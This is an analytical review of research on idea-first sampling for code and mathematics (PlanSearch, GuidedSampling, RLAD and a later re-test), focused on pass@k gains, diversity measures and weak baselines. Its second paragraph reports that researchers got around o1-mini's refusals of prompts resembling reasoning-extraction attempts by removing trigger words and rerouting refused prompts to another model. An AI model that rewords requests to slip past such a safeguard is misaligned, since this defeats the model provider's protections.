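Limited room for improvement can't fully explain o1-mini's small gain on LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started from a similar score on HumanEval+, 88.9% after 200 direct attempts, and PlanSearch raised it to 98.5%. That removed 86% of the remaining failures, compared with about 5% for o1-mini on LiveCodeBench. The comparison is rough, because the last unsolved problems in a programming competition are probably harder than those in a set of short exercises. But it suggests that o1-mini's training, or the difficulty of the remaining problems, also limited its gain.

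The o1-mini run also departed from the standard method. OpenAI's system refused about 40% of the PlanSearch prompts, probably because they looked like attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues got the refusals below 0.5% by removing the words "step", "steps" and "quote", sent the prompts that were still refused to GPT-4o, and dropped the pseudocode stage. They also had to run the model at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. The result is a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to reasoning models, but one model tested on one benchmark with an altered procedure is too little evidence to establish that they don't.

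### The first attempt and public tests

PlanSearch lowered pass@1 for several models, since spreading attempts over more ideas leaves a smaller share for the most likely one. The drop was most noticeable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, the combination that also had the highest pass@200. On LiveCodeBench, PlanSearch needed at least four attempts to clearly outperform direct sampling. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have concluded that PlanSearch made Claude worse at programming.

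Many uses of a model allow only one or a few attempts, so Wang and colleagues tried to recover the benefit with fewer submissions. Each problem has a few public tests, which a contestant can run before submitting, and hidden tests that decide the result. They discarded every program that failed a public test and submitted only from the rest. With this filter, PlanSearch reached 77.1% on LiveCodeBench in 20 submissions, about the same as the 77.0% it had reached in 200 without it. Filtering also raised PlanSearch's pass@1 well above that of repeated sampling.

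Filtering reduces only the number of submissions. The model still writes the whole pool of several hundred programs, and the evaluator still runs all of them on the public tests. Filtered pass@20 and ordinary pass@20 therefore describe very different amounts of work, despite sharing a name. The method also depends on tests that are easy to run and catch most wrong answers, which programming competitions provide but many other tasks do not.

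### Measuring the diversity of ideas

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether variety was really the cause of the gains, so they devised a score for it. For each problem, they took up to 40 programs and formed every possible pair. GPT-4o-mini first described each program in words, then judged whether the two programs in a pair used the same idea. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (pairs with the same idea) / (all pairs).

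D is the chance that two programs picked at random use different ideas. The paper's text describes it as the chance that they use similar ones, but the formula gives the opposite. Suppose six of ten programs use binary search and the other four use a hash table. Of the 45 pairs, 15 + 6 = 21 share an idea, so D = 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. If a model used k ideas equally often in a large pool of programs, D would be close to (k − 1)/k.

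This is better than counting distinct ideas, because the count is two whether 40 programs split 39 to 1 or 20 to 20 between two ideas. D is 0.05 for the first split and 0.51 for the second.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the average diversity of each combination of model and method against its relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200. On LiveCodeBench, the diversity scores ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Combinations with higher diversity tended to have larger gains, both there and on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They think an evaluator could use the diversity score to predict how much a model will gain from more attempts.

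The correlation is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, partly because the gain is measured relative to pass@1. A method that goes from 40% to 60% has a relative gain of 50%, while one that goes from 30% to 60% has a relative gain of 100%, even though both end at the same score. PlanSearch often starts from a lower pass@1, so some of its larger relative gain comes from doing worse on the first attempt.

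High success can also produce low diversity. A model that solves a problem almost every time tends to write the same correct program repeatedly and has little to gain from more attempts. Low diversity and a small gain would then appear together without one causing the other. This may partly explain why o1-mini, whose programs were not very diverse, fits the trend. Comparing problems with similar pass@1 scores would help separate the two explanations.

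The score takes no account of quality, either. Forty different wrong ideas get a perfect 1.

### Which parts of PlanSearch matter

Wang and colleagues tested which steps were responsible for the gain by removing or changing them one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench.

- **Size of the subsets.** Limiting subsets to one observation worked about as well as allowing two. Allowing three was slightly worse. They chose two mainly because it yields more programs.
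- **Number of layers.** Deriving further observations from the first ones raised pass@k once k was above about 50. They stopped at two layers to limit the cost.
- **Steps between observations and code.** The written solution, the second solution and the pseudocode each made only a minor difference.

So the gain seems to come mainly from the observations. Combining them in pairs, which gives PlanSearch its distinctive tree, contributed little on this model. That fits with IdeaSearch achieving most of the improvement without any observations to combine.

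These tests don't show why the observations help. The observations may contain useful ideas, or they may help only by making each prompt different, which would vary the output regardless of their content. Replacing them with irrelevant sentences would distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't describe such an ablation.

### Base models and tuned models

If variety matters, a model's training should affect how much it gains from repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, in addition to the two versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite described earlier.

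On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, all three base models matched or beat their tuned versions at high enough k, despite a much lower pass@1. On LiveCodeBench, only the DeepSeek base model did so, although Wang and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with both it and Llama-3.1-8B. When they filtered solutions by public tests, the base models almost always beat the tuned versions' pass@1.

The difference between benchmarks could have a cause other than a loss of variety in tuning. HumanEval and MBPP are old and widely copied, so base models may have seen many of their solutions in training. Given enough attempts, a base model could then recall a correct program. Wang and colleagues chose recent LiveCodeBench problems to avoid this, and the effect mostly disappeared there. It could also have disappeared because those problems are harder, and the two Llama models may have been too weak for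 either version to show the benefit of variety.

### Evidence from outside the original group

Independent evidence about PlanSearch itself is thin. OptiLLM, an open-source tool by Asankhaya Sharma that applies such methods to existing models, includes its own version of PlanSearch. Its documentation gives results for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench from September 2024:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
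|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 43.9 | 50.61 | 53.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini with PlanSearch | 44.03 | 59.31 | 63.5 |

The improvement of about ten points at k = 10 is close to the 11.6 points that Wang and colleagues found for this model at k = 200, and here pass@1 did not fall. However, OptiLLM's direct score after ten attempts, 53.25%, is almost the same as Wang and colleagues' after 200, which suggests that the two tests used different problems or settings. The documentation specifies neither for this test. It also describes the result as a 20% improvement at pass@5, but its figures show a relative improvement of 17%, or 8.7 percentage points. This developer's report was not peer reviewed, and it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

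*MutaGReP* (2025) applies a similar idea to writing code that uses an existing repository. GPT-4o searched through a tree of plans, each tied to parts of the repository, and then wrote code from the resulting plan. Compared with giving it only the instruction, the tree search raised the average score by 15.8%, and a single chain of planning steps raised it by 7.6%. This comparison is useful because both methods plan before writing, but only the tree search explores alternatives. The score measures the code's overlap with a reference solution. Code can overlap heavily with a correct program and still fail to run, so these gains are not comparable with a rise in pass@k.

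## Later experiments in mathematics, science and reasoning models

Wang, Cassano and colleagues tested PlanSearch only on programming. Handa and colleagues extended idea-first sampling to mathematics and science with GuidedSampling, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Other groups have trained models to write useful ideas or supplied ideas to models that reason at length.

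### How GuidedSampling works

1. The model reads the problem and names the one theorem or concept that would help most. The prompt tells it not to attempt a solution.
2. The model reads the problem again, along with the concepts named so far, and names a new and different one.
3. This repeats until the list reaches a maximum length, K, or the model replies that it has nothing to add.
4. For each concept, the model writes M solutions. Each prompt contains the problem and a single concept.

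With a budget of 100 solutions, five concepts get 20 solutions each. Listing the concepts adds few calls to the model. Handa and colleagues report an average of 104.75 calls per problem, compared with 100 for repeated sampling and 154 for Tree of Thoughts.

An idea in GuidedSampling is usually just the name of a theorem, so it holds much less information than the written solutions in PlanSearch. Different names can also refer to the same approach. One MATH problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The direct solutions used one concept, polar coordinate conversion, while those from GuidedSampling used six, including the distance formula, the Pythagorean theorem and inverse circular functions. Several of these six are parts of the same calculation, because converting to polar coordinates means finding a distance, which uses the Pythagorean theorem, and an angle, which uses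 an inverse function.

### Results on four benchmarks

The main study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It covered MATH, HumanEval, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four answer options) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems in mathematics and science). Handa and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem with each method and estimated pass@50 from them. They also tested a larger model, Gemma-3-27b-it.

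| Benchmark | Average gain in pass@50 for the two small models, in points | Gemma, direct | Gemma, GuidedSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.8 | 81.00% | 83.80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 11.87 | 70.20% | 92.42% |
| HumanEval | 11.28 | 83.54% | 94.51% |
| OlympiadBench | 3.08 | 33.19% | 43.52% |

These gains depend on a weak baseline. Labiad and colleagues later found that the advantage on MATH problems largely disappeared when direct sampling used less restrictive settings.

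The paper gives two averages for the small models' gains, about 21.6% in the abstract and 16.01% with the main results, but the average across the four benchmarks is 12.0. The four gains add up to 48.03, which gives 16.01 only when divided by three. An appendix supports the 12.0, with an average pass@50 of 60.2% for GuidedSampling and 48.2% for repeated sampling. These figures also show that the gains are percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. The relative increase is 25%. Handa and colleagues never derive the 21.6%, which probably comes from a chart that shows only the better model on each benchmark.

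The GPQA-Diamond results are hard to interpret because random guessing among four options would almost certainly produce a correct answer at least once in 50 tries. A method can therefore raise pass@50 just by varying its answers, which may explain part of Gemma's 22-point gain.

Majority voting is a useful check because it doesn't use the answer key. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama scored 23.23% with either method, while Qwen scored 20.71% with direct sampling and 20.20% with GuidedSampling, all below the 25% expected from guessing. Across the eight combinations of small model and benchmark, GuidedSampling raised the average accuracy of majority voting from 32.80% to 35.87%. It scored higher in three combinations, the same in one and lower in four. The average gain disappears without Llama on HumanEval, which gained 25 points.

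Results on other models and tasks were also mixed. On MATH, GuidedSampling raised pass@50 from 85.71% to 90.00% for GPT-4o-mini and from 71.80% to 80.80% for Phi-4-mini-instruct. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Qwen reached 98.94% with direct sampling, which left almost no room for improvement, and 95.66% with GuidedSampling.

### Too few ideas

Qwen also did worse with GuidedSampling on HumanEval. It averaged 1.13 distinct concepts per exercise, compared with 7.58 for Llama, so nearly all of its solutions to a given exercise followed the same idea. Since the two models gained an average of 11.28 points on HumanEval, Llama must have gained more than 22.

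Handa and colleagues then gave Qwen the concepts Llama had written. Qwen's pass@50 rose to 83.53%, 3.65 points above direct sampling, or about six more exercises out of 164. So Qwen could use a varied list of concepts even though it had failed to write one. The test doesn't show whether the gain came from the content of Llama's ideas or only from the greater variety of prompts.

The harm from listing more concepts depends partly on how good the later ones are. On average, 19.8% of solutions from the first concept were correct, compared with 16.2% from the fifth. This suggests that spreading the budget over more concepts lowered the success rate only slightly. However, the two averages cover different problems, because the model named a fifth concept on only 46% of them, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest.

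Handa and colleagues used the number of ideas that performed best. If they chose it using the test problems, the comparison favors GuidedSampling, because they did not tune the baseline similarly.

By the paper's count, solutions from GuidedSampling used an average of 4.75 distinct concepts per problem, against 4.04 for repeated sampling. That is a small increase given the 12-point gain in pass@50. But the count does not measure how evenly the solutions are spread among the concepts, which was the most striking change in the AM-GM example.

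### Fine-tuning on the results

Handa and colleagues also used GuidedSampling to produce training data. They generated solutions to 10,000 problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics training set, and kept the solutions with the correct final answer. They then fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the solutions alone, and another to list ideas, choose one and solve the problem with it in a single response.

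| Training data | MATH | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.20 | 28.28 | 39.02 | 19.56 | 30.0 |
| Repeated sampling | 44.78 | 40.08 | 55.78 | 10.83 | 37.9 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 56.63 | 44.44 | 49.51 | 18.36 | 42.2 |
| GuidedSampling, solutions only | 47.98 | 50.61 | 55.95 | 20.21 | 43.7 |
| GuidedSampling, ideas and solutions | 60.06 | 40.23 | 59.21 | 20.47 | 45.0 |

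All scores are pass@5, in percent. Training on ideas and solutions raised the average by 7.1 points over training on repeated samples. The gain of about 9.7 points in the abstract uses the better of the two GuidedSampling versions on each benchmark, so no single trained model achieved it.

The gain came from additional attempts. At pass@1, the model trained on ideas and solutions averaged 29.4%, and the one trained on repeated samples averaged 28.6%. On OlympiadBench, most of the difference at pass@5 arose because training on repeated samples cut the original model's score almost in half, while training on ideas and solutions left it about the same.

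### Lists of ideas and trained idea writers

Handa and colleagues contrast their method with RandIdeaInjection, which a different group proposed in 2025. In RandIdeaInjection, the model also lists distinct ideas, but the prompt for each final answer includes the whole list. The model can then choose which idea to follow, so a poor one doesn't use up a fixed share of the budget. But a good, unfamiliar idea has no guaranteed attempts, and the model may keep choosing the same one. By the yield argument, the list should work better than separate prompts for a model that can recognize a promising idea, and worse for one that can't. Handa and colleagues did not test the two designs against each other.

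Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), including most of the team behind RandIdeaInjection, later studied varied sampling. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, they report that meaningful changes to the prompt help more as diversity increases, though how much more depends on the task.

A model can also learn to write better ideas. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write ideas, called abstractions, and another to use them. An abstraction is a short description of a technique, a useful fact or a common mistake. Qu and colleagues created examples for the idea writer by having OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini summarize what had worked in earlier solution attempts. They kept only the abstractions that raised a solver's success rate.

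Reinforcement learning then improved both models. The reward for an abstraction was the solver's average success rate when using it. The solver received a reward for a correct answer only if its prompt included an abstraction. Without that rule, it could have learned to ignore the abstractions.

A model trained this way to write ideas might solve the problem and pass on the answer. Qu and colleagues told it not to, and used a judging model to check for leaked answers. An abstraction that doesn't reveal the answer can still contain much of the work needed to solve the problem. In an early test on grade-school mathematics, only o4-mini's long, detailed abstractions helped consistently. In GuidedSampling, by contrast, the name of a theorem was supposed to be enough.

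Labiad and colleagues also train an idea writer, but they leave the solver unchanged and use no examples from a stronger model. Any gain from their method must therefore come from the ideas, whereas in RLAD the solver changes too.

### Variety without ideas

A model can also produce more varied solutions without writing ideas first. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called ODD on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing one token after another. ODD generates solutions in batches of 16. At each step, it compares the words each solution is likely to contain with those in the solutions before it in the batch, then shifts the probabilities away from the overlap. The shift is smaller where the model has low confidence, to keep the text coherent.

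Lamont and colleagues tried five temperatures with and without ODD. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, the best pass@16 was 83.4% without ODD and 88.6% with it. On HumanEval, the best scores were 42.7% and 51.6%, respectively. Generation took about 4–6% longer with ODD. Comparing each method at its best temperature is fairer than fixing one temperature for both, but ODD was also tried at six strengths, which gave it more chances to score well by luck.

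Like the evenly spaced random numbers in QuasiMoTTo, ODD raised pass@k through variety alone. ODD works only on diffusion models, but in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Khanh, Zhu and colleagues propose varying a model's reasoning by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Do ideas help reasoning models?

PlanSearch barely helped o1-mini, the only reasoning model that Wang, Cassano and colleagues tested with it. Experiments on later reasoning models have mostly tested whether the models can use ideas they did not generate themselves.

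In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave models difficult brainteasers with and without a human-written hint. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics with hint | Logic | Logic with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 54.0 |
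| DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 58.0 | 56.0 | 37.8 | 41.6 |

All three reasoning models improved on both sets, though only by 1.6 to 5.6 points (o3's gain in mathematics is about eight problems). On the 50 hardest mathematics problems, the hints did not change the scores of o3 or DeepSeek-R1, while Gemini's rose from 34% to 44%. Either the first two models needed something other than the hint on those problems, or 50 problems were too few to show an effect. The grading adds some uncertainty because o3 marked every answer, including its own, but Han and colleagues checked its marking on 20 answers per model and found no errors.

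Qu and colleagues gave o4-mini abstractions from their trained idea writer and tested it on a benchmark they don't name. Its pass@1 rose from 80.38% to 85.83%, and its pass@4 from 84.77% to 90.00%. Variety between attempts can't explain the pass@1 gain, so the abstractions must have led o4-mini to better approaches than it usually took, or supplied part of the solution. The idea writer was a weaker model trained on abstractions that o4-mini wrote for other problems. The result shows that o4-mini can benefit from this kind of advice, but not that it would have produced the same advice if asked.

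The main experiments on RLAD used Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. They compared RLAD with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't use abstractions.

| Training and prompt | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, problem only | 33.75 | 20.21 | 86.41 |
| No further training, with abstractions | 36.25 | 22.14 | 78.01 |
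| DAPO, problem only | 37.92 | 21.67 | 86.41 |
| RLAD, problem only | 38.04 | 23.54 | 87.25 |
| RLAD, with abstractions | 42.45 | 24.84 | 88.35 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent. Without further training, the model gained about two points from abstractions on the two harder sets and lost more than eight on AMC 2023, where it was already doing well. After RLAD training, abstractions raised accuracy on all three sets by 1.1 to 4.4 points.

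Qu and colleagues report an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but in their table accuracy rises from 37.92% to 42.45%, a relative gain of 12%. Even if an oracle picks the best of four abstractions for each problem, accuracy is 48.33%, a relative gain of 27% over DAPO.

When the two trained models generated equal numbers of solutions on AIME 2025, the RLAD model with abstractions solved 87% of problems at the largest budget, and the DAPO model without them solved 82%. The models differed in training as well as prompts, so the abstractions may not account for the whole gap.

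Abstractions also helped on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. On 90 puzzles, they raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 14.0% to 18.0% and its pass@16 from 24.7% to 33.2%. Here the gain was about twice as large with 16 attempts as with one, as would be expected if different abstractions led to different solutions.

None of these experiments tested whether a large reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 does better by writing its own ideas first than by well-tuned direct sampling on the same budget. Handa and colleagues did not test any models of this kind, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore still unclear whether idea-first sampling raises the scores of current systems.

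The question may also become harder to test, because researchers are building the same procedure into reasoning models. *OPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to outline several different strategies and then reason along each one. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026), the model opens several lines of reasoning within one response and summarizes them before continuing, and training encourages those lines to differ. Such a model already searches through ideas when asked only for a solution, so an evaluator who compares "direct" with idea-first sampling would be comparing two idea-first methods.

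## An independent re-test with a stronger baseline

On MATH, GuidedSampling beat direct solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. In September 2026, Labiad and colleagues, a separate group at Meta, Paris-Saclay and New York University, repeated the comparison with settings that let the solutions vary more, and the advantage disappeared. They then built a new version of the method that beat the stronger baseline on hard problems, and ran several controls to find out why.

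### Repeating GuidedSampling with looser settings

The re-test used Qwen2.5-Instruct models in five sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It paired each size as idea writer with each size as solver, for 25 pairs. Labiad and colleagues kept the original prompts and still had the idea writer name one idea at a time. They changed only how the solver sampled, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for both methods. On each MATH500 problem, they drew 100 solutions with each method and estimated pass@50.

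| Solver | Direct pass@50 | Change with its own ideas | Range of changes across all five idea writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 89.2% | −0.6 | −1.8 to −0.6 |
| 3B | 93.8% | −0.6 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
| 7B | 95.9% | −1.8 | −2.2 to −0.8 |
| 14B | 96.0% | −1.1 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| 32B | 96.2% | −0.5 | −1.8 to −0.5 |

GuidedSampling did worse than direct sampling in 24 of the 25 pairs, by an average of about one percentage point, or five problems out of 500. These losses are small and have no confidence intervals. The five pairs that share a solver also share a baseline, so a baseline score that was high by chance would make all five look worse. The results are therefore good evidence that the gain disappeared, but they only weakly support the claim that the ideas did harm.

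The 21.8-point average gain that Handa and colleagues reported on MATH also suggests that the first baseline was weak. No score can exceed 100%, so direct sampling averaged at most 78.2%. In the re-test, the same two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged 91.0% without any ideas, about 13 points above that maximum. Some of that difference could come from the grading or from the choice of problems, since the re-test used MATH500, which is only part of MATH.

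With a top-p of 0.5, changing the prompt is one of the few remaining ways to get varied solutions, and adding ideas changes the prompt. With looser sampling settings, solutions sampled directly, without ideas, also vary.

Labiad and colleagues do not report a run at the original settings, which would have shown whether the earlier gain reappeared in their set-up, so some other difference between the two studies may have contributed to the differing results.

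The Qwen models also averaged only 1.02 to 1.68 ideas per problem. With a single idea, GuidedSampling is just repeated sampling from a slightly different prompt. To see whether this explained the result, Labiad and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 3.18 ideas per problem. It scored 86.7% with its ideas and 88.1% without them. They conclude that the baseline's settings explain the result, not the number of ideas. They ran this check on only one model, but it is one of the two on which the original claim was based.

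The larger solvers had little room to improve because they already solved 96% of the problems with direct sampling. The 1.5B solver could have gained almost 11 points, but it scored lower than direct sampling with each of the five idea writers. The re-test covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the original gains on HumanEval, GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench would hold up against the stronger baseline.

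*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning scores also change with decoding settings, prompt format, random seeds and even hardware. In its more careful tests, reinforcement learning gave little or no significant gain on distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers.

The conflict between doing well on one attempt and doing well across many, which Chen and colleagues saw with temperature, also appears with reasoning. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), having the model think before answering improved single answers in 44 of 60 comparisons, but improved coverage, the useful outcomes found across several attempts, in only 36.

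Some methods still outperform sampling at a higher temperature. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested a method that varies the first token of a model's reasoning, using fine-tuned versions of two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B. The method generally beat sampling at temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, most clearly with 8 to 32 attempts. With 64 attempts, sampling at those temperatures sometimes matched or slightly beat it.

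### A revised method on harder problems

Labiad and colleagues next changed both the method and the problems, but kept the looser settings for direct sampling. In their version, the idea writer analyzes the problem and then lists up to ten ideas in a single response. They tell it not to solve the problem and to give specific ideas rather than ones as general as "algebra". The solver gets one idea at a time, described as a potentially useful hint.

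The average number of ideas rose to 4.2 for the smallest writer and almost 10 for the largest, but some of the ideas amounted to the same approach. In one MATH problem, a bag holds two red and two green beads. Someone draws a bead three times, replacing it with a red one each time, and the task is to find the probability that all the beads end up red. The ideas included a tree diagram, a step-by-step calculation of each change, and a Markov chain (a model of random moves between states). All three lead to adding up the probabilities of the same three sequences of draws.

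Each solver's test set consisted of the MATH problems it had failed 100 times in a row. Direct sampling still solved some of them in new attempts.

| Solver | Problems | Direct pass@50 | Change with its own ideas | Best change, with the idea writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 493 | 18.4% | −1.4 | +3.3 (32B) |
| 3B | 274 | 16.6% | +0.4 | +5.2 (14B) |
| 7B | 185 | 11.0% | +8.0 | +9.7 (32B) |
| 14B | 176 | 12.6% | +7.4 | +7.4 (14B or 32B) |
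| 32B | 178 | 11.8% | +6.6 | +8.8 (7B) |

Ideas raised pass@50 in 22 of the 25 pairs. The three larger models gained 6.6 to 8.0 points from their own ideas, while the two smaller ones gained almost nothing or scored lower. The quality of the ideas also mattered. Across the five solvers, ideas from the 1.5B model raised scores by an average of 1.7 points, while ideas from the 32B model raised them by 6.2.

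The gain was much smaller outside the Qwen family. On 424 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed, its own ideas raised pass@50 from 25.2% to 26.1%. Labiad and colleagues take this as confirmation that the benefit is not specific to Qwen, but the difference is only about four problems.

They also ran the original one-at-a-time procedure on the Qwen models' hard problems. It gained an average of 2.0 points across the 25 pairs, compared with 4.5 for the revised method. On MATH500, with the same settings, it had lost about one point. Changing the problems was therefore enough to turn a small loss into a small gain, without improving the ideas.

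A filter of this kind favors any change of prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally good overall, but each solves some problems that the other never does. If an evaluator keeps only the problems that the first prompt failed, the second will look better, and vice versa. The filter is reasonable for testing whether ideas help solve problems that direct sampling misses, but not for testing whether they raise the score on a whole benchmark.

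The effect on the whole benchmark would probably be tiny. A gain of 6.6 points on the 32B model's 178 problems is about 12 problems. The full MATH test set has 5,000, so the model's score would rise by about 0.2 points if the ideas did not lower accuracy on the other problems. Labiad and colleagues do not report how the revised method performs on the full set.

### The main experiment

The largest test used DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the solver. Labiad and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems that the solver had failed 128 times in a row. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write ideas for the solver, using 10,776 other problems that the solver got right less than 5% of the time.

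During training, the 7B model wrote eight lists of ideas for each problem, and the 32B model wrote 128 solutions for each list. Reinforcement learning then made the more successful lists more likely. The 32B model itself never changed. Labiad and colleagues tried two rewards:

- Under the any-success reward, a list scored 1 if at least one of its solutions was correct, and 0 otherwise.
- Under the best-idea reward, a list's score was the success rate of its best idea.

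A list of ten ideas that yields one correct solution would get the full reward under the any-success rule but only about 0.08 under the best-idea rule. The best-idea rule therefore gives more reward for an idea that reliably leads to correct solutions than for one that succeeds by luck.

After 200 training steps, they tested both trained writers on the 1,000 held-out problems and on 1,382 problems from Omni-MATH 2, an olympiad-level set that they filtered in the same way but did not use for training. Each method had 128 solutions per problem. The gains are in percentage points over direct sampling, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

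| Source of the ideas or hints | DeepMath pass@1 | DeepMath pass@128 | Gain | Omni-MATH 2 pass@128 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 0.23% | 19.0% | – | 11.3% | – |
| Ten generic hints | 0.32% | 22.6% | 3.6 (0.8 to 6.3) | 11.2% | −0.1 (−1.9 to 1.7) |
| Untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 28.9% | 9.9 (6.9 to 12.8) | 15.0% | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| The 32B solver itself | 0.82% | 33.8% | 14.8 (11.7 to 17.9) | 15.3% | 4.0 (2.0 to 5.9) |
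| 7B model, any-success reward | 1.48% | 35.3% | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) | 15.3% | 4.0 (2.0 to 5.9) |
| 7B model, best-idea reward | 2.18% | 39.2% | 20.2 (17.0 to 23.4) | 18.6% | 7.3 (5.3 to 9.4) |

Labiad and colleagues computed the intervals with a paired bootstrap, resampling the test problems 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between the two methods each time. Each resample uses the same problems for both methods, so one with many hard problems lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. The intervals do not account for how much the result might change if the idea writer were retrained.

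Ten fresh batches of 128 directly sampled solutions per problem had an average pass@128 of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so direct sampling's weak result was not just bad luck.

In paired comparisons on DeepMath, the solver solved 5.4 percentage points more problems with ideas from the 7B model trained with the best-idea reward than with its own ideas (interval 2.4 to 8.6). The gain over ideas from the same 7B model before training was 10.3 points (7.2 to 13.4). On Omni-MATH 2, the corresponding gains were 3.3 points (1.2 to 5.4) and 3.6 points (1.5 to 5.6).

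The best-idea reward's lead over the any-success reward is less secure. In longer training runs, the any-success version caught up by about step 300. The best-idea version later became unstable, and its pass@128 fell to about 28% around step 750 before partly recovering.

With the best trained ideas, a single solution was more than nine times as likely to be correct as a direct one, but only about one in 46 was correct. Variety between attempts cannot explain a gain in pass@1, either here or when Qu and colleagues gave o4-mini abstractions.

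### Controls for wording, leaked answers and the number of ideas

Wang and colleagues did not determine whether PlanSearch's observations helped only by varying the prompt. Labiad and colleagues tested this possibility for their own method with ten fixed hints that could apply to almost any problem, such as working backwards or looking for symmetry. The hints raised pass@128 from 19.0% to 22.6% on DeepMath but made no difference on Omni-MATH 2.

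A stricter control shuffled the trained model's ideas so that each problem received a list written for another one. Pass@128 was 23.9%, compared with 39.2% for the right ideas. About 5 of the 20 points gained over direct sampling therefore required no relevant content, while about 15 depended on matching the ideas to the problem. This split is approximate because an idea from another problem can mislead the solver as well as vary its output, so the control may understate the gain from variety alone.

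Labiad and colleagues also measured how much the solver's reasoning varied, using the Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of different solutions in a set. The score was 50.4 for direct sampling, 53.5 with generic hints and 73.0 with the best trained ideas. The size of these differences depends on how similar two solutions must be to count as alike, and they chose the setting that separated the methods most. They argue that the order of the scores matches the order of the gains in pass@k. However, ideas from the untrained 7B and 32B models produced almost equal variety (63.3 and 62.9), yet the solver solved 4.9 percentage points more of the problems with the 32B model's ideas, so the quality of the ideas mattered as well as their variety.

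A trained idea writer might also learn to solve the problem and include the answer in its list. To check for this, Labiad and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to compare each idea with the known answer. It flagged 0.44% of ideas as revealing the answer, and 3% of problems had at least one flagged idea. If the check caught every leak, leaks could explain at most 3 points of the 20-point gain.

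Ideas could contain part of the working without giving the answer. One problem defines h₀(x) = x² and makes each later function the integral of the previous one from 0 to x. The task is to add up all the functions. Before training, the 7B model's ideas were to recognize a pattern and use the series for the exponential function. After training, one of its ideas included the first two integrals, x³/3 and x⁴/12, and a proposed general form. The solver succeeded only with the ideas produced after training.

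The final control held the budget at 128 solutions and varied the number of trained ideas that shared it.

| Number of ideas | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@128 | 22.7% | 28.1% | 32.7% | 36.5% | 39.8% |

Pass@1 stayed between 2.15% and 2.44% throughout. With one randomly chosen idea, the solver was about ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt as with direct sampling, but its pass@128 was only 3.7 percentage points higher. The yield analysis predicts this pattern when a few ideas work well and most hardly work at all. Pass@128 was still rising at ten ideas, the maximum allowed.

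The first idea on a list was the weakest on average, leading to a correct solution 1.3% of the time. The fifth was the best, at 2.7%. An evaluator who asks for only one idea may therefore miss much of the benefit.

### A model's own ideas and a trained helper's ideas

The 33.8% and 39.2% scores on DeepMath measure different things. For the 33.8% score, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote both the ideas and the solutions, and only the prompts changed, so the rise from 19.0% is evidence about what that model can do by itself. It could write ideas that led it to solutions it rarely reached directly.

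The 39.2% is the score of two models working together. To learn which ideas worked for this solver, the 7B model needed feedback based on known answers and about 13 million of the solver's solutions (200 batches of 64 problems, with 1,024 solutions per problem). The result shows that the 32B model can solve more problems when it gets good advice, but not that it could have produced that advice itself, so an evaluator should not report 39.2% as its unaided score.

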